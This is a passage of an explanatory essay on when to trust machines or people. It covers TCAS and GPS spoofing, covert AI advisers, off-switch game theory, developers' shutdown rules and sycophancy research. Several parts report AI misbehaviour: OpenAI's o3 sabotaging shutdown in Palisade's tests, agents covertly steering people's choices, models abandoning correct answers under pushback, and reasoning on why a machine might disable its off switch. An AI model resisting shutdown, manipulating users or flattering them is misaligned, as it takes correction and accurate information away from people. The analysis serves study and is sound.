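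The machine's accuracy hardly changes. It is still right in 882 of the 1,000 cases and in 65% of the disagreements, so an organisation that only counted errors would keep following it.

The result depends more on the harm per error than on the number of attacks. If errors in attacked cases did only ordinary harm, following the machine would cause about 94 units of harm and would still be better than following the person. With 20 attacks, following the person becomes better once an error in an attacked case is about six times as bad as an ordinary one. If it is 100 times as bad, two attacks in 1,000 cases are enough to make following the person better.

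If everything else stays the same, the person must also get about one of the 20 attacked cases right for their judgement to be the better one to follow. Even that may be difficult, since Mirsky's unwarned radiologists were fooled by all but about 6% of the tumour removals.

An organisation can keep some of the machine's advantage by letting people overrule it only where an attack is likely. Suppose a bank knows that only 50 of its 1,000 payments are large enough to be worth attacking, and all 20 attacks target those payments. If the bank follows its clerk when the two disagree about those 50 and follows the software in other disagreements, the cost falls to about 81 units. However, the bank has to guess correctly what attackers want, and they may switch to smaller payments once they learn the rule.

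### Weaknesses in TCAS

TCAS, which orders pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close, relies on radio messages that carry no proof of who sent them. Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024), in *On a Collision Course*, showed in a laboratory that an attacker could use this to make non-existent aircraft appear and trigger false orders.

*Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, a January 2025 warning from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes two weaknesses. One makes the fake aircraft possible, and CISA said no remedy was available. The other lets an attacker impersonate a ground station and disable TCAS's orders on some aircraft. Airlines can fix the second weakness by upgrading the aircraft's transponder or moving to ACAS X, a newer collision-avoidance system.

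CISA gave the second weakness the higher severity score, 8.2 out of 10 compared with 6.1 for the first. A crew that receives a false order can still question it, which isn't possible when the order never arrives. The agency judged that both attacks required very specific conditions and were unlikely outside a laboratory. It had no reports of anyone using them.

### False alerts near Washington

Less than six weeks later, on the morning of 1 March 2025, crews approaching Washington National Airport began receiving TCAS orders to descend away from an aircraft that nobody could see. In *Unknown Target*, Longo, Ratto and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the events from radio recordings and the data that aircraft broadcast. Over three hours, eight aircraft received TCAS orders and two more received only the milder traffic advisory. Three crews broke off their landings. Two crews said they were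 at roughly 1,200 feet when the order came. Controllers in the tower knew of no other traffic there.

Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the Navy had set off the alerts while testing anti-drone equipment, despite a warning from the FAA (Fortune, 2025). According to Flying, the Secret Service denied testing any such system in the area that day. In April, two senior Democrats in the U.S. House of Representatives wrote that the FAA had traced the alerts to a Secret Service anti-drone system at a nearby military site. They wrote that, according to the FAA, the Secret Service had operated the system outside the agreed limits and without notice.

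Longo and colleagues argue that a transmitter on the ground was imitating an aircraft. Faulty equipment is an unlikely explanation, because aircraft from two manufacturers, built between 2004 and 2021, recorded the same kind of intruder. It stayed at an almost constant altitude and seemed to move along with each aircraft, but no one saw it, although visibility was good. The researchers place the most likely source close to the restricted airspace around the vice president's residence.

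They consider the events consistent with a deliberate cyberattack. The evidence for a false signal is strong, but a location can't establish who sent it or why. The location fits the FAA's account, but it would also fit an attacker who wanted the government to be blamed. The distinction made no difference to the crews, because either source would have produced the same order in the cockpit.

### Whether to obey an order that may be false

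Pilots must obey TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise, mainly because the other crew may be relying on them to do so. This reason doesn't apply to a fake aircraft, which has no crew, but pilots can't tell whether an aircraft is fake in the five seconds they have to respond.

Obeying is usually still the better choice. If ignoring a real order is 1,000 times as harmful as obeying a false one, the crew should obey unless the chance that the order is real is below about one in 1,000. The chance will rarely be that low for a single suspicious order.

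If an attacker sends many false orders, each one makes the next less believable. Obeying can also become more dangerous, since a false order in crowded airspace could send an aircraft towards another. *On the Feasibility of Exploiting Traffic Collision Avoidance System Vulnerabilities* (2020) warns that under some conditions an aircraft with TCAS could be more likely to collide than one without it.

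Smith and colleagues tested how pilots respond to repeated false orders. Thirty Airbus pilots each flew a simulator in which invisible aircraft set off up to ten alerts. After an average of four or five orders, 26 of the pilots stopped them by switching TCAS to a less sensitive mode. Eleven of the 26 ended up putting it on standby, which also turned off the traffic warnings. Of the four who left it fully on, three kept obeying because they thought it riskier to go without, and the fourth didn't know about the less sensitive mode.

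An attacker who can't directly cause a collision might therefore still persuade pilots to turn off their collision protection. The experiment may overstate how quickly this would happen. The pilots knew the study was about cyberattacks and had no second pilot to consult. The simulated attacker could also follow them over a large area, which would be hard in reality. But all 30 pilots said they would have responded the same way in a real aircraft.

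### False terrain warnings

Modern terrain-warning systems use satellite navigation to place the aircraft on a stored map, and they warn the crew to pull up if the ground ahead is too high. IATA, the airlines' trade association, lists them among the systems that depend on satellite positions. Spoofing, the transmission of false navigation signals, can make the system place the aircraft in the wrong position on the map. The crew may then get a "pull up" warning over open sea or, more dangerously, no warning as they approach a mountain.

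The 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup, an aviation industry group, considered this the greatest safety concern it examined. According to its findings on the website of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, the warning system may not work properly even after the real signal returns. The group called the number of false alerts "astounding" and feared that crews were starting to see them as normal.

The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) advises crews at cruising altitude to switch off the part of the terrain warning system that looks ahead on the map, if their procedures allow it. They lose little, because no mountain reaches 35,000 feet. An older part of the system measures height above the ground by radio and doesn't need satellites. The crew must remember to switch the map function back on before descending, and it may still be using a false position.

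Crews close to the ground can't safely assume a warning is false. Smith and colleagues also triggered false "pull up" warnings as their pilots came in to land. On the first approach, 20 of the 30 pilots broke off the landing. When the warning sounded again on the second approach, only one of those 20 broke off again. Eleven switched the system off and eight landed despite the warning. They were right to distrust it, but they had good visibility and knew where they were. A crew flying in cloud among mountains would have much less reason to be confident.

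The FAA updated its guide to satellite-navigation interference in March 2026. AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* reports that the guide lists signs of spoofing, such as a sudden change in the clock, positions that disagree and false terrain warnings. The guide tells crews to compare their position with sources that don't use satellites, use ground-based landing aids, and report the problem to controllers immediately. In an earlier alert, described in AVweb's *FAA Advises Using Analog NAVAIDS In Spoofing Areas*, the FAA advised airlines to plan to use conventional radio beacons in affected areas and to follow the manufacturer's instructions.

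The FAA guide's list of possible consequences, quoted in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide*, also includes effects on pilots, such as mistrust of cockpit systems and delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts. But the guide is neither formal policy nor regulation, as Beauchamp points out in *FAA Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Interference Resource Guide*.

It is hard to say how many accidents such interference has caused. In May 2026 a King Air, a small twin-engined aircraft, crashed fatally near Ruidoso, New Mexico, while the US military was jamming GPS in the area, which blocks the signal instead of faking it. FlightSafety notes that the preliminary report doesn't establish how much the jamming contributed.

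### Advisers with a hidden aim

People can check a false alarm, but an AI adviser that secretly favours one of several reasonable options may never give a plainly wrong answer.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin, Anthropic, 2026) studied this in experts' judgement calls in research. Pistillo and colleagues report that people chose the option their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour 86% of the time. Measuring the agent's influence also requires knowing how often people would have chosen the same option with a neutral agent. If that were 50%, the agent would have changed about a third of all decisions, but if it were 80%, the effect would be small.

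*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports that, in emotional scenarios, people who talked to a covertly manipulative agent shifted towards a harmful option in 42.3% of cases, compared with 12.8% for people who talked to a neutral one. The rate was almost the same (41.5%) when the manipulative agent was given explicit psychological strategies.

Covert influence doesn't always work, however. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot covertly argued against people's views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up, but over eight weeks their opinions changed little. Those who used the chatbot more didn't shift further, although they were more likely to encounter its argument. One plausible explanation is that people already have opinions on a political question, whereas someone who asks an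 agent to compare unfamiliar options has little basis for questioning its advice.

Telling people that an agent is manipulating them may not stop them from following its advice. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that pointed out an agent's manipulative tactics. People's trust in the agent's good faith fell more than their intention to rely on its advice. They didn't necessarily think it less competent, which may be why they were still willing to use it. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that AI companies plant flawed proposals among those their agents make and measure how many the staff reject.

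### Attacks on people

If people make the final decision, attackers can target them instead of the machine. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. In 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas customer-support staff to hand over customers' data. Better training might have helped the Arup employee, but it doesn't stop staff from taking bribes.

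Sometimes the person in control is the danger. In March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The terrain warning was correct and sounded until the impact, but the system could only warn. A system that could pull the aircraft up, and that the co-pilot couldn't disable, might have saved them. But such a system could also act on a false signal and take control from a competent crew.

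A machine can also catch an attack that people might miss. In 2016 thieves used the Bangladesh central bank's credentials to ask the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for nearly $1 billion. Screening software helped stop most of the payments by flagging the word "Jupiter", which was in the address of the receiving bank's branch and was also the name of a company under sanctions. Staff then looked more closely. At another bank, an employee questioned a payment because the thieves had misspelled "foundation". About $81 million still got through. The "Jupiter" match was a coincidence, but the software found it because it screened payments that seemed to come from a trusted customer.

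Reversing the earlier calculation covers attacks on people. Suppose someone deceives the person into giving the wrong answer in 20 cases, while the machine stays 90% accurate. The table also includes a rule for checking every disagreement by other means. Each check costs half a unit and always finds the right answer. The figures again leave out cases where both are wrong.

| | Follow the machine | Follow the person | Check every disagreement |
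|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80 | 180 | 130 |
| 20 attacks on the machine | 1,678 | 176 | 135 |
| 20 attacks on the person | 78 | 1,976 | 136 |

When nobody attacks the machine, following it works best. Checking does worse on ordinary days, but it does almost equally well whether an attacker targets the machine or the person, so it suits a bank that doesn't know whether criminals will go after its software or its staff. It is less useful to a pilot with five seconds to respond, and it fails if the attacker can corrupt the check too.

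### Independent channels

Two sources protect against tampering only if an attacker has to corrupt them separately. If an attack on each has an independent 10% chance of success, both attacks succeed 1% of the time. Several cockpit displays that take their position from the same satellite receiver offer no such protection, because if the receiver is deceived, they will all show the same false position.

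Another part of Smith and colleagues' experiment shows how much a separate source helps. A false landing signal guided pilots towards a point about two kilometres too far along the runway, but they could check their height against the view of the ground, the charts and the lights beside the runway. Twenty-six of the 30 pilots broke off the first approach, and the other four landed by sight. Many then switched to another means of navigation. But those who broke off did so at an average of 930 feet, with little more than a minute to touchdown, and bad weather would have hidden the runway for longer.

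A check that takes too long to help one crew can still help later ones. Longo and colleagues developed a way to estimate where a false TCAS signal comes from, using data that the affected aircraft already broadcast. In simulations of the type of attack they consider most likely, its typical error was 855 metres. Applied to the Washington data, it narrowed the source to about 4.3 square kilometres after two aircraft had encountered the signal, within 40 minutes of the first alert. The alerts went on for three hours, so controllers with such a tool could have sent investigators to the area and routed later flights around it. The method assumes a single, stationary transmitter, and it would miss some more sophisticated fakes because TCAS broadcasts less information about them.

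### Signed data

A digital signature lets a receiver check who sent a piece of data and whether anyone has altered it since. If a scanner signed each CT scan as it was taken, the hospital's software could reject a scan if someone had later added a tumour to it. Since July 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites have offered a similar check on their navigation messages, though only to receivers built to use it.

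A signature shows where data came from, not whether it is true. A bribed employee can sign a false record, and an author can sign a paper that contains hidden instructions. Adding signatures can also mean replacing equipment, which takes years. Until every aircraft can sign its messages, TCAS has to either accept unsigned messages or ignore real aircraft. Longo and colleagues accept that this would make cryptographic protection hard to introduce. While unsigned messages are accepted, an attacker can imitate an aircraft with older equipment, and the false aircraft near Washington appeared to have an older transponder.

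### Offline fallbacks

A fallback keeps the work going when nobody can trust the main system. Aircraft can use ground-based radio beacons, and a hospital can have radiologists read scans without the software. Fallbacks need upkeep, because a radiologist who never reads unaided may lose the skill. The United States has closed many of its radio beacons as aircraft have moved to satellite navigation, but it keeps a smaller network as a backup.

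Attackers can also target the fallback. The false landing signal in Smith's experiment imitated the kind of ground-based aid that crews might turn to when satellite navigation fails. But an attacker would need equipment near the target airport to do this, whereas a single satellite-navigation spoofer can affect aircraft over a wide area.

The attacker may even want people to stop relying on the machine, as when false alerts lead pilots to switch off TCAS. Organisations therefore do better to decide in advance which signs of tampering justify doing so and how much to turn off. Setting TCAS to show traffic without issuing instructions keeps more of its functions than putting it on standby. Crews can practise this in a simulator, and 28 of the 30 pilots in Smith's study thought such training would be valuable. Some also warned that careless training could teach pilots to ignore alerts, most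 of which will be real.

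## Whether an AI system should give way to a person it thinks is wrong

An AI agent that works on someone's computer may be able to ignore an order or block an attempt to shut it down. Its developer therefore has to decide how it should behave when its own answer implies the person is making a mistake.

### Giving way in action and in belief

An AI system can give way in action, by stopping when told to or carrying out an order it would not have chosen, or in belief, by dropping a correct answer because the person objects. Suppose an agent is about to pay an invoice, and a clerk who wrongly thinks the invoice is a duplicate tells it to stop. The agent can cancel the payment and still report that the two invoices are different. If it agrees that they are the same, the clerk loses the information needed to spot the mistake.

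Accepting a stop is also different from obeying a contrary order. A stopped agent usually does no further harm, but carrying out the order may itself cause harm. An agent told to pay a fraudster could refuse and still let a clerk switch it off.

### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked what would give a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone. Their machine aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

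Suppose the machine gives its plan a 70% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the machine waits and the person knows whether the plan is good or bad, the plan goes ahead only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average.

The machine gains by waiting because the person's choice gives it new information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than not waiting, and is strictly better when the machine's estimates allow for the plan turning out either good or bad.

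Real people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly at a rate e, whether the plan is good or bad, then

value of waiting = 0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

This is more than 1 when e is below about 46%, so the machine should defer even to a fairly poor judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err less often when more is at stake, which strengthens the case for deferring. In this example, someone who wrongly blocks the good plan 27% of the time might wrongly allow the bad one only 12% of the time, which makes waiting worth about 4.4.

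They also derive a general formula for a machine whose estimate of the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here r measures how strongly the person's willingness to allow a plan rises with the plan's true value, and c is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the person's knowledge, and the second is what the machine would lose if the person pressed the switch at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the bell-curve assumption typically unrealistic and extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

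The machine has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident that its plan is good. In the table, only this confidence changes, and the values stay at +10 and −20.

| Machine's confidence | Acting at once | Waiting for a person who never errs | Waiting is better if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% of the time |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% of the time |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% of the time |

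This is a serious weakness if the confidence is misplaced. Suppose the machine assigns a 99% chance of being good to plans that are good only 70% of the time, and the person errs 10% of the time. The machine calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 8.9, so it acts. Acting is actually worth 1 and waiting 5.7, so the machine disregards the person in exactly the situation the off switch is for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a machine that knows the person's wishes perfectly can make this mistake, because it may lack a fact that the person has.

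A machine that is too unsure of what people want can't choose useful plans, so designers can't solve the problem by making it doubt everything. In simulations, the loss grew as the machine had more options. The model also assumes that the person's decision is the machine's only source of information. If the machine could learn the same thing elsewhere, it might have a reason to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

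Not everyone should be able to switch an AI system off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a very poor judge of its driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

Stopping can be harmful too, for instance if a car halts in a fast lane. If being switched off has a value of −5 instead of 0, waiting in the original example is worth 5.5 − 15e and beats acting only if the person's error rate e is below 30%. The safe stop that Article 14 requires would reduce this harm.

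The game also gives the machine a reason to object before the person decides. If its objection cuts the person's error rate from 30% to 10%, the value of waiting rises from 3.1 to 5.7. But the machine can also talk someone out of a correct decision. Arguing also takes time, so in an emergency the machine should stop first and explain afterwards.

### The case for sometimes disobeying

A machine that always obeys can never do better than the orders it receives. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, argue that a machine which has learned what people want can serve them better by sometimes disobeying. They accept that a self-driving car should let its owner take over if the owner thinks it is going too fast in snow, but argue that it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident.

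In their model, a person gives a robot an order in each round, and the robot chooses whether to follow it. The person cares about several features of each action, such as speed or price, and gives each a weight. The robot doesn't know the weights, so it estimates them from all the orders so far and takes the action that scores best on its estimate. One odd order therefore has little effect on the estimate after many sensible ones.

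Milli and colleagues study a robot that learns what a person wants from the person's orders. They prove that the best such robot does better than an obedient one whenever the person sometimes gives a poor order. As it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for the person. Disobeying helps more when the person makes many mistakes, but the robot also learns more slowly then, because the orders are a less reliable guide to what the person wants.

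The proof depends on the robot having a correct model of what people care about. For example, a passenger who is afraid of tunnels might keep ordering detours. A navigation system that considers only time and fuel would treat those orders as mistakes and drive into the tunnel. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models left out features that mattered to the person disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that simply obeyed.

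Considering too many features was much less harmful. If the system also considered scenery, which the passenger doesn't care about, it would obey a little more than necessary but still learn what the passenger wants.

A robot can also test its own model of what a person wants. Milli and colleagues had a robot obey its first ten orders unconditionally while checking whether its model could explain each one. If the model often couldn't, the robot treated it as incomplete and kept obeying. This improved results when the model was missing features and did no harm when it wasn't. But the simulated people were cooperative, with stable wishes and random mistakes, which makes them easier to learn from than real people.

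Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err towards obedience. This fits the off-switch example, where the danger came from a machine that was wrong about its own reliability. A firm rule that the machine must accept being stopped protects against that error, whereas a rule that lets it resist only when it is sure does not. The firm rule does mean that some good plans are stopped when the person is wrong.

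### What developers ask of their models

Three large developers have published rules that lean towards the firm version. One is Microsoft, which released a draft code for its in-house models, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, for public consultation in September 2026. The code bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, as Bishop reported in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026). According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), it ranks human control above finishing a task, and a model must fail the task if the only alternative is to work around the rules.

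The 37-page draft is meant to guide models from 2027, as Revell noted in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). The draft is therefore evidence of what Microsoft intends, not of how its present models behave.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* asks models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining "faithful to human intent and oversight". The new version adds the principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report.

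Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that, under OpenAI's Model Spec, OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. A developer's instruction or a safety limit can therefore override a user's order.

OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* defends this chain of command "even when some people might disagree with the result in a particular case". It explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that models should not pursue this goal on their own initiative, because OpenAI values people's autonomy and intellectual freedom. Unlike the argument that machines are unreliable, this one would still apply if the model's judgement were excellent.

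Anthropic's rules for its Claude models more explicitly allow refusal. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, and to comply with a genuine request from Anthropic to stop even if it disagrees. Claude may still say that it disagrees, and may decline to take part in something it considers seriously unethical, as a conscientious objector would. It may not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape control to get its way. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values or mistaken beliefs without knowing it.

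Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* covers the company's general-access models, and it acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

So all three companies want their models to accept being stopped. Some cases are still hard, such as when two people with equal authority give opposite orders, or when stopping would itself hurt someone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

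Writing a rule down doesn't ensure that a model follows it. Anthropic admits that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". OpenAI has said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and warned that the computer would shut down before the model had finished. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still did so in seven. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that the resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems. The model may therefore have resisted because the original instructions left the priority unclear,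 but a person hurrying to stop an agent may also give unclear instructions.

### How models respond when users object

AI researchers call giving way in belief sycophancy, meaning that a model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. This comes partly from training, because developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to an accurate one. In a 2024 study by Philippe Laban and colleagues, models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when asked whether they were sure, and their accuracy fell by 17% on average.

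*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, September 2026) put 210 questions to 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The questions were split equally between requests for facts, explanations and advice. After each answer, a simulated user objected, for example by calling the answer false, asking for better evidence or denying that the model was qualified to advise. Each objection came in a mild, a medium and a strong version, which produced 32,340 replies.

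| What the model did with its original answer | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Kept it | 65.0% |
| Softened or modified it | 18.4% |
| Abandoned it | 15.1% |
| Replaced it with a different answer | 1.5% |

The models were far more accommodating in tone than in substance. They praised, agreed with or apologised to the user in 85% of replies and openly pushed back in only 2%. About a third of replies contained an explicit apology, but 59% of those kept the original answer. A user who reads "I apologise" as a correction may not notice that the answer is the same.

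Models differed widely in how often they abandoned their answers, from 0.8% of replies for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model. The differences didn't follow the models' general ability, which suggests that developers' training choices matter more than size. Each model's behaviour also varied with what the user said. When the user said the model's advice could cause harm, GPT-5.2 kept its answer much less often than usual, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its answer more often.

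When asked for advice, models often referred the user to someone else. They did so in 57% of replies about health and 49% of those about law, compared with 6% on factual questions. Referral can be sensible when neither the user nor the model can settle the dispute, but it can also be a way of avoiding the question.

Alnasser and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the factual answers were correct before the user objected, so abandoning one was nearly always a mistake. But the 15% in the table also covers explanations and advice, where softening or withdrawing an answer may be reasonable, so it isn't the rate at which models give up correct facts.

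The study has other limitations. A language model classified the replies, and it was much better at detecting whether an answer had been kept than at judging how much it had changed. Each conversation contained only one objection, while earlier research found that models become less accurate under repeated pressure. The tested models are older than the best ones of late 2026, which could behave better or worse.

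### When an objection should change the answer

A model that never changed its answers would be no better than a sycophantic one, because users are sometimes right. How much weight it should give an objection depends on how much more often the user objects to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose a model gets 960 of 1,000 factual answers right, and a user objects to 36 of the 40 wrong answers but also to 96 of the right ones. An objection then raises the chance that the answer is wrong from 4% to 27%. The model should check its answer again, but keep it unless the check turns up a problem.

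If a more knowledgeable user objected to the same 36 wrong answers but only 19 right ones, an answer the user objected to would be wrong 65% of the time. A model that couldn't check its answers should then usually give way. In Alnasser and colleagues' experiment, the simulated user objected to right and wrong answers alike, so an objection was no evidence that an answer was wrong. A model can't usually know how reliable its user is, and a stronger tone is poor evidence of reliability. A reason or a source is more useful because the model can examine it.

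Sycophancy also hides the disagreements that people need to see. In the 1,000 cases from earlier, the machine was right and the person wrong 180 times. If the machine dropped its answer whenever the person objected, those cases would look like agreement, and no tie-breaker would see them. When the two agreed, they would then be right only 80% of the time, instead of 97%. A hospital can avoid this by having its software record an answer before it learns the radiologist's, and keep that answer on file even when the radiologist overrules it.

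## Who is morally responsible when a person and a machine share a decision

When a person and a machine together make a wrong decision that hurts someone, people want to know whom to blame. Philosophers since Aristotle have usually set two conditions for blame. The person must have known what they were doing and what might result (knowledge), and they must have been able to act differently (control). Ignorance is no excuse if it is the person's own fault. For example, a doctor who never opened a patient's notes can't plead that they didn't know about an allergy.

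A shared decision can divide the knowledge and control required for moral responsibility among several people. Suppose a radiologist suspects a bleed, accepts the software's finding that the scan is normal, and the patient dies. The radiologist could have overruled the software but had no way to find out why it had missed the bleed. The developer understood the software and could have improved it, but knew nothing about this patient. The hospital's managers chose the software and set the radiologist's workload, but never saw the scan. Perhaps none of them had enough knowledge and control to deserve much blame.

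### The responsibility gap

Responsibility is usually easier to assign for ordinary machines. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes the traditional rule, under which the operator is responsible for what a car or a gun does when it works as specified, and the manufacturer is sometimes responsible when it doesn't.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that it is unfair to blame the maker or operator of a machine that learns for some of the harm it causes. Such a machine changes its behaviour in response to what it encounters, so neither of them can fully predict or control what it will do. Blaming the machine makes no sense either. Society must therefore give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap", in which nobody meets the usual conditions for blame.

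Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose a weapon chooses its own targets and deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned the army that this could happen. It would also be unfair to blame the commander, who couldn't control which target the weapon chose. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks an army can fight justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, so he concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

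*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the problem to AI agents, since neither their users nor their developers completely control what they do.

### Replies to the gap

One reply is to trace responsibility back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but we blame them for choosing to drink and drive. Similarly, a developer can't foresee which scans its software will misread, but it can foresee that there will be some, so it can test for such errors and warn hospitals. A commander who launches a weapon that sometimes picks the wrong target also takes a known risk. So Matthias concludes too quickly that if nobody could have predicted a particular error, nobody is to blame for it.

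Tracing works only if someone was careless earlier. If the developer tested the software thoroughly, the hospital introduced it carefully and the radiologist examined the scan properly, tracing leads back to people who did nothing wrong.

Another reply is that someone can accept responsibility in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior official could agree, before an army uses a robot, to answer for whatever it does. That official would have a strong reason to demand good tests. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone blameworthy, and an army could pay a scapegoat. The proposal is more convincing for other kinds of responsibility, such as explaining what happened and putting it right. Parents take this kind of responsibility when they apologise for a window their child has broken. Trystan Goetze's similar account of developers' responsibility, included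 in the survey in *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), holds that people can bear vicarious responsibility for a machine because they are morally entangled with what it does.

Some philosophers, whom *The Accountability Horizon* calls deflationists, think these gaps are not a serious problem because existing institutions can handle them. If a well-maintained tyre bursts and kills a passenger, there may be nobody to blame, but insurers can still pay the family and engineers can improve the tyre.

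This seems right for rare accidents that happen despite proper care. It is less reassuring when an organisation can choose between a clerk whom people would blame and a machine that nobody would blame, because the organisation then has a reason to pick the machine even if it is worse. John Danaher also pointed out in 2016 that people who have suffered a serious harm often want someone punished, and may punish the wrong person if nobody deserves it.

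### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US accident investigators' report, reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash.

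| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | |
| 1.5 | Switches to "other" and plans to steer around her | |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds back braking for one second | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
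| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |
| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them.

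Uber deliberately included the one-second delay to avoid violent braking for false alarms, and relied on the driver to act in a real emergency. But the software did not alert the driver when the delay began. When the alert sounded, the car was less than 4 metres from Herzberg and needed about two seconds to stop.

The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking system. Uber had disabled it during self-driving because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

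Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down 23 times in about the last three minutes before the crash. Her lawyers said she was reading work messages on another phone, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Either way, she wasn't watching the road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

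Investigators also found serious failings at Uber, whose self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. In autumn 2017 the company cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It filmed its drivers but rarely checked the footage. When it did check, between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules, so it knew about the problem. Vasquez had already completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and people who watch a reliable machine for long periods tend to stop paying attention.

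The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. These findings are about causes, because the NTSB doesn't assign blame.

Prosecutors did have to decide whom to charge. In March 2019 a county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but recommended that police investigate Vasquez further (Shepardson and Somerville, 2019, *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash*). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, according to Meyer (2019).

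### The moral crumple zone

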